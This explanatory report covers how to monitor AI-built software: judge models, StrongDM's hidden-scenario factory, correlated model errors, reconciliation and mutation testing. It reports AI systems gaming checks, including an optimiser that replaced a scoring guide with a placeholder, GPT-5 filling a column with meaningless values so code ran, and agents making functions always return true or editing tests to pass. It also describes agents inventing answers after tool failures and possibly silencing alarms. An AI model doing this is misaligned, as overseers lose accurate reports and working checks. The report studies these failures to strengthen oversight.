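Only one of the ten failures came from a model's judgement. The model reported the text as cut off, but it had received an incomplete text. The other nine failures were in the ordinary code around the model, where a stronger model would not have helped.

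*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case. An automatic optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to those of reference reviewers. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any ratings. The surrounding program filled in 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

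Wahi concludes that fixed checks should be able to override a judge, and never the reverse. Wu's search for quotes follows this principle. But fixed checks need testing too, since a fixed rule produced the two false accusations.

It is unknown how well Wu's judge works, because the stored tests left it out and it did not run on any of the 12 days in force. Other studies suggest that its performance will depend heavily on what information it receives. Kumar and colleagues had three models check claims with and without the source document. The models scored 56.5% to 58.7% without it and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A judge would likewise need the notes behind the digest to recognise an invented conference acceptance, and some reason to check the digest when no text rule has fired.

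Running a judge on everything would remove the second obstacle, but it can produce more alarms than people can check. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes model judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model may have been wrong in some cases, but analysts could not rely on the flags. Once, an upgrade to a judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although accuracy had not actually fallen.

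MagicSchool then rewrote the judges' instructions, chose a model for each task and, for many tasks, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. On artificial test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The company had used the same cases to choose the settings, so live results may be worse. Repeated runs remove only random errors, and different models can still make the same mistake.

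*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using model judges mainly for screening and catching regressions, and rechecking them against human labels after every model update. Wu has settled on a similar arrangement, in which the automated reader checks for known patterns every day and a person still reads the output each week to look for new ones.

For the monitors themselves, Wu had more success auditing the code and asking what each check would report if the thing it checked had already failed. One program, which checked an audit log for tampering, returned "ok" when the entire log was gone.

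## A software factory that tests with hidden scenarios

Wu could catch faults by reading the assistant's output because the assistant was already running and Wu was its only user. A company that sells software has to judge it before release, usually by checking that the code runs and passes its tests, but code that meets both conditions can still do the wrong thing.

### Code that runs and is wrong

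In January 2026, Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described a small test of this in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. In simplified form, it used two lines of Python:

```
data = read_csv("data.csv")
data["new_column"] = data["index_value"] + 1
```

The file has no column called `index_value`, so the second line fails with an error naming the missing column. Twiss sent this error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. Changing the code can't supply the missing data, so a good answer would point out the problem or help the user find it.

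Twiss judged all ten of GPT-4's answers useful. Most either explained that the column was probably missing or added code to report this. GPT-4.1 printed a list of the existing columns in nine of its ten answers. GPT-5 made the code run every time by using each row's position in the file instead of the missing value, which filled the new column with meaningless numbers.

This was only one task, and the ban on commentary discouraged the simplest honest answer. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But its repair shows why the fact that code runs is poor evidence that it is correct. The original error would have led someone to check the file, whereas the next program to use the new column will accept the numbers.

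Experiments with failing tools support the same conclusion. Kaynar and colleagues found that most agents that invented an answer had accepted the faulty data immediately, without repeating the tool call. Agents that repeated the call three or more times invented an answer in only 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. Developers could at least tell agents what to do when a tool fails, but Sethi and colleagues found no such instruction in any of the nine prompts they checked from production frameworks.

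### Security holes behind passing tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security holes in code that had passed its tests. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or roles. Some tasks were to write a secure version of an insecure example, and others were to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

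The researchers first checked that each result was valid Python and passed the available functional tests. They then ran a security scanner and a program that scored how easily an attacker could exploit the code. In 252 runs, the code passed the functional checks but failed at least one security check. After reading these cases, the researchers confirmed 170 silent failures. In 39 of them, the agent had added a relevant defence that an attacker could still get around.

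| What the agent did | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a necessary protection | 82 | Kept a dangerous command and only renamed the variables around it |
| Added a new hole | 52 | Wrote a secret key into the code |
| Built a defence that doesn't hold | 36 | Compared file paths as plain text, which an attacker can get around |

The 170 cases are about one run in six, but that fraction doesn't estimate how often agents leave security holes, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures and did not read code that both security tools had passed. All seven frameworks also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

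Some frameworks gave one copy of the model the role of reviewer. In one task, a program had to open files that users named. The planner did not restrict users to one folder, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that every function was there and approved the result. Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the holes in the confirmed cases. This may understate how often reviewers catch holes, because the 170 confirmed cases would not include a hole that a reviewer caught and the agents then repaired.

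On 26 tasks, at least three of the frameworks left the same type of hole, and these account for 107 of the 170 cases. An obvious possible cause is that they all used the same model, though they also had the same tasks and nearly the same prompts. An overseer who asked several of them for a second opinion would often have received the same mistake again.

### From tests to user stories

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use a company's servers, databases and other systems. A three-person team there builds software under the rules that people neither write nor review the code. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, explained this approach in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (February 2026), where he calls it a software factory. According to StrongDM's blog, people still state what the software should do, which situations it must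 handle and what limits apply.

The team started in July 2025 and didn't get far until it added tests. The agents then took shortcuts to pass them. If a test only checks that a function returns "true" in one case, an agent can pass it by making the function return "true" in every case. Adding more tests to the codebase would not have solved this, because an agent that can edit a test can make it fit faulty code.

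McCarthy's team therefore moved to scenarios, which describe from start to finish what a user wants to do. The team often stores them outside the codebase, as machine-learning researchers set aside data to test a model after training. If this keeps the agents from editing a scenario, they can't weaken it, and if it also keeps them from reading the scenario, they can't write code that fits only that scenario.

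Some of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same request can lead to different results. A single pass or fail would say little about such software. McCarthy replaced it with a score called satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would likely satisfy the user / all observed runs.

A language model makes that judgement for each run.

The software also has to work with other companies' services, which limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat heavy test traffic as abuse. StrongDM's agents therefore built working copies of six of these services, including the messaging service Slack and Okta, which companies use to manage employee accounts. Unlike mocks, which return scripted replies, the copies behave like the real services. For example, when a simulated employee posts a message in the Slack copy, others can read it.

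McCarthy traces the approach to late 2024, when a revision of Claude 3.5 began to accumulate correct work rather than errors over long coding jobs. The studies of coding agents that build on their own changes suggest that this works much less well once a mistake goes unnoticed, so the factory depends on its scenarios to find mistakes before the next change builds on them.

### Maya changes department

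Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes a demonstration he saw when he visited the team in October 2025. Simulated employees with Okta accounts introduced themselves in the copy of Slack and were about to need access to various systems. An invented scenario in the same style might read:

*Maya joins the finance department and asks in Slack for access to the budget spreadsheet. She gets it within a few minutes. When she moves to sales, she loses it.*

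Suppose the coding agent has written this function, which decides who can open a document:

```
def may_open(employee, document):
    return True
```

A narrow test that puts Maya in finance and checks that she can open the budget will pass. The scenario goes further:

1. A script creates Maya's account in the Okta copy, assigns her to finance and puts the budget in the copy of Google Sheets.
2. A simulated Maya asks for access in the Slack copy. The software under test reads her message and lets her open the budget.
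3. The script moves Maya to sales in the Okta copy.
4. The simulated Maya tries the budget again, and it opens.
5. A language model reads the record of the run and judges it unsatisfactory.
6. The coding agent learns that the scenario failed and changes the function.

Even in this simple case, someone has to decide whose satisfaction counts. Maya may be happy to keep the budget, but her employer has a complaint, so someone has to tell the model to judge the run from the employer's side.

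Now suppose the agent writes a function that really looks up Maya's department. Her request still goes through a language model, which may misread it, so the factory runs the scenario 40 times with different wording. If 38 runs are satisfactory, the score is 95%. In one of the two bad runs, the software may have asked Maya an unnecessary question, and in the other it may have let her keep her access to the budget. Both runs lower the score equally, although only the second is a security failure.

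An average over many scenarios can hide even a scenario that fails every time. If a team runs 20 scenarios 40 times each, and one always fails while the others never do, satisfaction across the 800 runs is again 95%. The team would need to check each scenario's score separately and define some outcomes, such as a former finance employee reading the budget, that block a release however rare they are.

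Finding rare outcomes takes many runs, which the copies make much easier. If Maya keeps her access in 1% of runs, the chance that 40 independent runs all miss the fault is 0.99^40, or 67%. With 1,000 runs, it is about 0.004%. StrongDM reports running thousands of scenarios an hour, so a test of that size would take less than an hour. It would precisely measure how the software behaves with the copies, but it would not show whether the software behaves the same way with the real Okta.

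### What repeated feedback gives away

Scenarios stay hidden only as long as the agents learn little about them from failing. In research benchmarks such as SWE-Maintain, the agents never saw the hidden tests' results. But StrongDM's agents work until the software passes, and Willison describes the scenarios as running constantly during development.

If the agent receives the message "Maya could still open the budget after moving to sales", it may add a rule that removes access to the budget when someone moves to sales. The scenario would then pass, but an employee who moves from legal to marketing would keep access to every legal document. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the agent fixed the only fault it knew about.

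Shorter feedback gives away less but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the agent learns only whether the scenario passed, and keeps proposing changes that don't fix the fault. Each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, because the judge makes a mistake or the run happens to avoid the fault. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If the factory accepts the first version that passes, it will then probably accept a faulty one.

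Withholding all feedback would also do harm, since agents in *BOBA* finished more projects when they learned of a failure and could try again. A reasonable compromise is to use most scenarios during development and run the rest only before a release. If the software does much worse on the reserved scenarios, the agents have fitted it to the development ones. Changing names, departments and documents between runs would also help. McCarthy's account compares the scenarios to data set aside from training, but doesn't mention a second set reserved for release checks.

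It also matters who writes the scenarios. According to StrongDM's blog, people define them, but a caption in McCarthy's account refers to an interface for "synthetic scenario curation and shaping". This suggests models generate at least some scenarios and people select and edit them. That is probably faster, but a model that omits access revocation from the code could also omit it from the scenarios.

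### When the copy is wrong

If an agent misunderstands Okta, it can build the same mistake into both the product and the copy of Okta, and the two will then work together perfectly. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's account, one commenter objected that a wrong copy produces wrong test results, so the factory has only moved the problem to the copy. Another, a former StrongDM customer, thought no team could build an exact copy from documentation or keep it up to date.

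One of StrongDM's two answers is to make the copies work with popular public client libraries, which are packages of code that programmers use to communicate with a service. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, aimed for full compatibility. The libraries are a good independent check because the people who wrote them didn't share the agents' assumptions. If a copy returned a date in the wrong format, a library would probably fail to read it. But a library is less likely to reveal that a copy removes access immediately when the real service takes ten minutes.

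The other safeguard covers this kind of behaviour. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team builds each copy from the service's published interface and from unusual cases it has observed, then compares the copy with the live service until the team stops finding differences. This is the stronger of the two safeguards, though its value depends on which requests the team compares.

Such a comparison can easily leave out misleading successes. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested language models on real services and found that 94 of 192 runs ended with a reply containing no records. In one, a model searched for "information_security", then for "security", and got nothing because the service's term was "it". The models tried another value in only 11 of the 94 runs and never found a matching record. Most of the answers expressed some doubt, but in 28% of the silent failures the model stated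 a false negative without expressing any.

An agent building a copy of a service might reasonably make the copy reject an unknown department with an error. The product would then handle that error and pass every scenario. In production, the real service would return an empty list instead, and the product might treat that as meaning nobody in the department had access to remove. The warehouse job's agent also confused a failure with an empty list, but here even an end-to-end scenario would pass, because the copy it runs against is wrong too.

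### Judges and attackers

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a similar objection to the satisfaction score. If the same kind of model writes the code, tests it and judges the result, more testing won't fully make up for the blind spots shared by all three steps. Bai and colleagues' study lends this some support, because it found frameworks that left the same security holes.

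The objection applies most strongly where a model has to interpret what happened. A short program can check whether Maya's account can open the budget, and it doesn't need information about what the coding agent intended. A model is needed for questions such as whether the Slack reply would have confused her. McCarthy uses a model on the grounds that fixed tests are too rigid for software that contains agents. They are too rigid for judging the conversation, but not for checking permissions. It is safer to let a fixed check overrule the model, as with the automated reader of the assistant's output.

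A harder problem is that most user stories describe well-meaning users. The Hacker News commenter who objected to the copies also pointed out that testers won't try attacking the database unless someone with engineering judgement tells them to. A scenario like Maya's would miss nearly all the holes that Bai and colleagues confirmed, because the software does what an honest employee asks. Willison was surprised that a security company had chosen to ship code nobody had read.

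The factory could include scenarios where the user is an attacker. For example, Maya might change the department name in her request or ask for a file outside her folder. StrongDM lists dangerous failures among the things it can test on copies, since a successful attack on a copied Okta hurts nobody. But the team has to think of each attack, or use a model that does. A reviewer reading the code might notice a hole without having thought of it beforehand, but the factory has no such reviewer.

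### After release

Scenarios that run on copies also can't show that the released product still works. Suppose Okta changes how it reports a transfer between departments. The copy still behaves the old way, so every scenario passes and the satisfaction score still indicates a healthy product at 95%, while real employees keep access they should have lost. This silent degradation may last a long time, because employees who keep too much access have little reason to complain.

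StrongDM's blog describes the factory as improving by "iterating against reality", but most of the testing that involves the six outside services uses copies of them. A commenter on Hacker News who was building similar copies asked how the team handles changes in the real services and whether it compares the real services' responses with the copies'. The *Digital Twin Universe* page says the team makes this comparison when it builds a copy, but doesn't say how often the team repeats it afterwards.

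Repeating it every day would turn the copies into a kind of monitor. When the real Okta and the copy reply differently to the same request, either the copy was always wrong or Okta has changed. The team could also run Maya's scenario every hour with a test employee on the live services. This end-to-end probe would catch a failed transfer whatever the cause. It couldn't run thousands of times an hour, for the same reasons StrongDM built the copies, but a single run would reveal a change that affects every transfer.

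### What outsiders can check

McCarthy's account contains no satisfaction scores, defect counts or comparison with software that people reviewed. One commenter on Hacker News reasonably asked for a rigorous quantitative evaluation. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the factory's success comes from hidden scenarios and how much from better models.

The team released some of its work, including CXDB, which stores the history of agents' conversations and has about 32,000 lines of code. It released a coding agent called Attractor as three specification files, from which users are supposed to have their own agent write the program. A commenter noticed that the team had merged CXDB's change history into one entry, so outsiders can't see which mistakes the agents made and corrected.

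Visitors also reported faults on the factory's own website. When one of them pressed the right arrow key to see the next picture, the site opened the next article instead. StrongDM's *Factory* describes a commitment to having models produce everything, presumably including the site. The fault is trivial, but it is typical of what scenario testing misses. The page loads, the pictures open and the key does something, so only a scenario in which someone browses pictures with the keyboard would reveal it.

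Willison was impressed by what three people had built in three months. He compared the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which he considers expensive but very effective. His main reservation was the price. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison put this at $20,000 a month per engineer and doubted that many products could support it. The figure covers all the agents' work, so it doesn't show what the scenarios and copies cost alone.

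Stanford Law School is more concerned about what happens when the software fails. If nobody has read the code, it may be hard to find out why it failed or who is responsible, and engineers who no longer read code may lose the ability to repair it. An agent could help diagnose the failure, though agents in SREGym often restored a service after misdiagnosing the fault. The school's claim that no person wrote the tests goes a little too far, since StrongDM says that people define the scenarios. Those scenarios are the best available record of what the company meant the software to do, and an investigator could start by checking whether any of them covered the failure.

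Other teams now work in a similar way. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes an open-source factory that reproduces reported bugs, writes and tests fixes, reviews changes and inspects the codebase on a schedule. It can work for hours without help, and the team behind Strands, a set of tools for building agents, uses it for much of its daily engineering.

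## What each monitoring design catches, misses and costs

Even if StrongDM ran Maya's scenario on the live services every hour, the test would probably miss a fault that affected only a few employees. Every design for monitoring a live system misses some faults, so overseers need to know which designs catch what others miss. Hidden scenarios are not in the table because they test software before release.

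| Design | Detects | Misses | Cost | False alarms | Who should own it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check | Crashes, lost connections | Wrong results | Very low | Few | The maintaining agent can |
| End-to-end probe | A broken path from request to result | Faults in requests unlike the probe | Low, plus removing test data | Few | Someone other than the agent |
| Semantic checker | Broken guarantees in live traffic | Guarantees nobody wrote down or tested | Work to build, some loss of speed | 1.5% of checks for T2C | The overseer approves changes |
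| Reconciliation | Lost, duplicated or altered records | Errors that both records share | Low once built | Some, from delays and cancellations | Whoever relies on the result |
| Missing-event alarm | Work that stopped or never began | Work done badly | Very low | Many in quiet periods | A service outside the system |
| Staged release | Damage soon after a change | Rare or delayed faults | Slower releases | Some, from chance differences | Whoever approves releases |
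| User reports | Problems nobody foresaw | Output nobody reads | Users' time and trust | Many | Support staff who can reach the overseer |
| Human sampling | Odd or absent output | Rare faults | Regular working time | Few | The overseer or a subject expert |
| Model-based reader | Known kinds of bad text | Absent output, plausible inventions | Model calls, checking of flags | From almost none to most flags | The overseer |
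| Sabotage test | Alarms that don't work | Kinds of fault nobody planted | Preparation, risk to the live service | Sets off real alarms on purpose | Someone who did not build the alarm |

### Comparing two records

Accountants reconcile a firm's books with its bank statement by matching the entries and investigating the rest. An overseer can do the same with software when two parties record the same events separately. In the online shop, the payment company lists the orders that customers have paid for, and the warehouse lists the orders it has received. A simplified comparison looks like this:

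```
paid = payment_company.orders(until="30 minutes ago")
received = warehouse.orders()
missing = paid - received
```

The last line finds every order that a customer paid for at least half an hour ago but the warehouse still doesn't have. The half hour leaves time for the job that runs every ten minutes. The comparison should match order numbers, not just totals, because one lost order and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

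This code can fail the same way as the warehouse job. If the payment company's list can't be fetched and the first line returns an empty list, `missing` is empty too and the comparison passes. The code should report how many orders it compared and raise an alarm if that number is implausibly low.

The shop's own database would be a poorer starting point for reconciliation than the payment company's list, because the checkout could lose an order before saving it, and the order would then be missing from both records being compared. The maintaining agent can also edit the shop's database. Reconciliation produces some false alarms, for example when a customer cancels or the shop holds an order for a fraud check. Each exception added to silence these alarms could also hide a real loss.

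### Alarms for events that did not happen

Most alarms respond to an event such as an error. A missing-event alarm responds when an expected event fails to occur:

1. The overseer picks an event that happens only if the system has done its job.
2. Each time it happens, a short signal goes to a separate service.
3. The service restarts a countdown.
4. If the countdown runs out, the service alerts the overseer.

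After the password change, the signals would have stopped if the warehouse sent one each time it received an order, but not if the warehouse job sent one each time it exited, because the job still exited normally. The countdown should run on a different machine from the job, since one crash could otherwise stop both.

The length of the countdown is harder to choose. If orders arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none arriving in t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose the shop receives 30 orders an hour at noon and one an hour at four in the morning. The chance of half an hour passing without an order is then about one in three million at noon, but 61% at four in the morning. The countdown would have to last about seven hours to keep that chance below 0.1% at the night rate.

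The shop can avoid the long wait by placing a test order every hour, day and night. At least one order should then reach the warehouse each hour, so a countdown of about an hour and a quarter is enough.

### One lost order in 200

The password change stopped every order, so almost any check of the result would have caught it. Suppose instead that the job silently skips customers with an apostrophe in their name, and that this affects 0.5% of orders. If a fault affects a share f of requests, the chance that at least one of n random probes encounters it is

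1 − (1 − f)^n.

With one random probe a minute, the probability of detection is 26% after an hour and more than 99% after a day. But the probes must vary as real orders do. If every probe uses the name "Test Customer", none has an apostrophe, and the probability stays at zero however many the shop sends.

The next table compares several checks for a shop with 400 orders a day. In this example, the password change happens around noon, a probe allows 15 minutes for an order to arrive, and reconciliation runs every hour.

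| Check | Every order is lost | One order in 200 is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Health check | Never finds it | Never finds it |
| The same test order every minute | About 15 minutes | Never finds it |
| A random, realistic test order every minute | About 15 minutes | 26% chance of meeting it in an hour, over 99% in a day |
| Alarm after half an hour without an order | About 30 minutes | Never finds it |
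| Reconciliation of all orders | Up to about 90 minutes | Up to 90 minutes after the first lost order |
| A person checks 20 random orders a week | Up to a week | 10% chance each week |
| Customers complain | Days | Days, and each complaint may look like a one-off |

Random probes work well here, but they would add 1,440 test orders a day to 400 real ones, and someone would have to stop the warehouse from packing them. Reconciliation checks every real order, so it can detect the fault only after a customer's order is affected. There is an 87% chance of that happening on the first day, but the shop can then send the order before the customer notices. An alarm based on the number of orders would miss this fault because the daily total normally varies by about 20, and the fault removes two.

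A staged release, which gives a new version to a small share of users first, could easily miss the fault too. If 5% of orders went through the new version for a week, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing even one affected order, and somebody would still have to notice it. The original error handler would also have passed such a trial, because it did little harm until the password changed weeks later. Claude Code's stale-session bug appeared after a pause of only an hour, so a trial could have caught it if someone had compared resumed sessions.

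### Why a second check may add little

A second check helps most when it fails on different faults from the first. If two checks miss faults with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss the same fault is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Halving the correlation lowers it to 8%. Replacing one check with another that misses only 10% of faults also lowers it to 8%, if the correlation stays at 0.5.

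Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they began building safety systems from separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Comparing outputs protects against a fault only if the two programs don't both contain it.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Without discussing their work, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

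Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. The specification was clear, so Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of geometry.

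*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. In the most common shared mistake, agents calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

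Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two others can easily outvote it. A group fails whenever two of its members share a mistake. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average.

### How often language models share mistakes

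Several recent studies have found that language models' errors are strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

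k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. Their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, so the models may do better on clear-cut questions, although Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

Models' errors are also correlated on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more they tended to agree when they were wrong.

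Combining models from different families also gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation.

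When models make many of the same mistakes, a majority vote can discard correct answers from the few that differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An overseer would therefore do better to investigate disagreements than to accept the majority's answer, though this takes more time.

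Asking judges opposite questions can reveal some of the errors that their agreement would hide. For example, two judges could separately assess the claims "the sources support this digest" and "the sources do not support this digest". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, and the overseer can tell without knowing which claim is true. In tests on simple factual claims, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal an error when both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

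None of these studies tested monitors of live software, so the exact correlations may not carry over. They suggest that a second check should use different information, not just a different model. Konstantinou and colleagues found that faulty code still misled models writing tests when they were asked to reason step by step, but hiding the code helped. A list of orders from the payment company provides even more independent information, because no model's interpretation of the code went into it.

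### Planting faults to test the tests

When a check has never raised an alarm, either there was nothing to report or the check doesn't work. Wu's 67 empty checks passed for months because they didn't work. Planting a fault can show which explanation is right.

Mutation testing does this for tests that run before release. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `return database.new_orders()` with `return []`, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the altered program, called a mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives and has exposed a gap. A test that only checks whether `fetch_orders` returns a list would let this one survive. The mutation score is

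mutation score = killed mutants / all viable mutants.

A cruder version replaces the code under test with a stub, a placeholder that does no real work. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) defines the vacuous-test rate as the share of passing tests that still pass with the stub in place. An overseer can understand either number without reading the code.

Planted faults are more informative than coverage, the share of lines of code that the tests run. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool that planted privacy faults in Meta's software and wrote 571 tests to catch them. A team that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded 277 of those tests.

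Mutation scores also show how weak agents' tests can be. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. Each mutant broke one requirement of the specification.

| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants killed | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
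| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |

Nearly all the tests were valid, but even the best suites missed more than four in ten planted faults. In one application, a command had to accept several files, and the planted fault made it ignore all but the first. Claude Opus 5's test used two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol's used one and missed it. Programs that the same models wrote from these specifications passed 87% to 93% of the reference tests, so the models had mostly understood the requirements.

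The comparison is strict because the researchers built the mutants so that the reference tests would catch all of them. People's tests may have similar gaps. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) concludes that Claude's tests are no worse than people's. A low mutation score is therefore a reason to improve the tests, whether Claude or a person wrote them.

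### Testing an alarm on the live system

A sabotage test applies the same idea to an alarm. For the shop's reconciliation, it could work like this:

1. Someone who did not build the alarm pays for a test order and blocks it from reaching the warehouse.
2. That person notes the time and tells nobody who would normally respond.
3. The alert should reach the overseer's phone within 90 minutes. An entry on a dashboard doesn't count.
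4. The person removes the block, checks that the order arrives, and cancels it.

This harms no customer, whereas changing the real database password would stop every order. Testing on a copy of the system would be even safer, but it could miss a fault in how the live alarm is connected, such as the setting that Wu's launcher never loaded.

Some companies deliberately cause much larger failures. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) describes Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly crashes live servers, and argues that operators must weigh the harm from such tests against what they learn. It also describes a more cautious exercise, the GameDay, in which a team injects faults under full control on a chosen day. *Resilient Microservices* (2025) recommends starting with faults that can affect only a small part of the system and having a way to undo them.

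Sabotage tests carry other risks. Somebody may forget to switch a detector back on, or dismiss a real failure as part of the exercise. Test data can contaminate real records, as when Wu's automatic tests added invented failures to the assistant's score history. If an agent responds to alerts, it may "repair" the planted fault by changing sound code, so the test should include a check of what the agent changed.

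A successful test shows only that the alarm works for that kind of fault. The blocked order would not show whether reconciliation detects a duplicate or a wrong address. A few such tests a year are still worth the effort, because without them a team could rely on a broken alarm for months.

### The cost of attention

Running more checks is usually cheap, but people have to deal with the alarms. Ten checks that each run every ten minutes produce 1,440 results a day. If each result has a 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, the overseer receives one or two false alarms a day. Requiring the same check to fail twice in a row before raising an alarm delays detection by ten minutes. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every two years, but they often aren't, because a network problem that lasts 20 minutes can cause both failures.

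Too many alarms can hide a real one. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, describes one case in which unrelated errors obscured the relevant messages, and another in which engineers assumed the problem would resolve itself.

Automatic monitors can raise false alarms more often than people do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. In Microsoft's other services, the rates were 3.8% for monitors and 4.8% for people, and people reported 13.7% of incidents, a much smaller share than in the AI services. The data end in February 2024, when nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so their monitors may have improved since.

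A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable if each one takes little time to dismiss. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for risky code changes before they go live. It looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Such a failure may indicate a bug or an intended change. Automatic filters reduced the results people had to review by about 70%.

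The team then asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. About 80% of the messages led to no confirmed bug, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each message. The same rate would be much harder to accept for alarms that wake someone at night.

It makes sense for the shop to send an urgent alert when paid orders are missing and to put weaker signals, such as an unusual daily total, in a report that someone reads each morning. Reconciliation, an hourly test order and reading real orders for half an hour a week would take little work. Semantic checkers and model-based readers take more work to build and maintain, so they suit systems whose guarantees or text nobody can easily check against an outside record.

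### What to demand without reading the code

An overseer who can't read the code can still require an external measure of whether the system achieves its purpose. For the shop, this could be the share of paid orders that reach the warehouse within 30 minutes. The overseer should choose the measure before the agent starts work, because an agent that has just written an error handler may suggest measuring crashes.

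The maintaining agent should not be able to edit the evidence or the alarms. Reconciliation therefore runs under a separate account, gets its data directly from the payment company and the warehouse, and sends alerts straight to the overseer. The agent can read the results and propose changes, but a person has to approve them. Otherwise, an agent asked to deal with a noisy alarm could silence it, just as it silenced the crashes.

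The overseer should also record the time to detection for each fault. Each entry should give the time the fault began, the time someone who could act learned of it, and who or what noticed it. If the password changed at noon on Monday and a complaint reached the overseer at 3 p.m. on Thursday, the time to detection is 75 hours, even if the repair took five minutes. The start time should come from logs or from the outside records, because counting from the first alert would make every detection look immediate.

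Like Wu's list of incidents, such a record leaves out faults nobody has found. A falling average could therefore mean the monitoring has improved or that it now finds only the easy faults. Sabotage tests help because their start times are known and the overseer can count the ones nobody noticed.

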